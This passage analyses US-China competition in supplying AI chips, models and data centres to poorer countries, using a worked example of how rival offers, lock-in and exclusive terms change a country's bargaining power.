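The review could put pressure on rich countries to pay for the UN's proposed sharing schemes, but it could not compel them. The United States also opposes a stronger UN role. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the country rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

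### Whether rivalry helps poorer countries

Two rival suppliers can give a poorer country bargaining power. Suppose an American package of chips and models is worth $100 million a year to a country, and a Chinese one is worth $70 million and costs $30 million. If the country could get only the American package, it would accept almost any price below $100 million, whether it paid in money or in political favours. With the Chinese offer available, it can gain $40 million by choosing that instead, so the most the American side can demand is

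$100 million − ($70 million − $30 million) = $60 million

The country loses this advantage if it already depends on one side. If choosing the Chinese package meant losing American cloud services it already uses, worth $50 million a year, the country would end up $10 million worse off than if it took neither package. The Chinese offer would give it no bargaining power, and the American side could again demand up to $100 million. A government should therefore seek competing offers before it builds its hospitals, universities and ministries around one supplier.

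Exclusive terms have the opposite effect. If the country could gain a further $10 million by using some Chinese models alongside the American package, the most Washington could demand would be $70 million. Banning this would make the American offer less attractive and bring the maximum back to $60 million. Such terms are easier to impose when chips, models and data systems are sold together rather than separately.

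Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates show how bargaining can work for countries with plenty of money and energy. They could pay for tens of thousands of chips and host large data centres, and the United States had an interest in keeping them from turning to China. Malawi cannot make a comparable offer. Low-income countries rent so little data-centre capacity that neither the United States nor China would lose much business without them. They do have votes at the United Nations, and some have minerals. They would probably get better terms by negotiating together, although a supplier could make a regional group harder to hold together by offering one member a separate deal.

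Governments face the most pressure to choose a side over data centres. American and Chinese companies run nearly all the cloud regions with AI chips, and a government cannot easily replace a data centre after a dispute. Models are much easier to mix. A university can run Qwen and Ergo on the same rented machine, keep copies of both, and use Claude for work that neither does well. Its government has to choose only if Washington or Beijing refuses chips to those who use the other's models.
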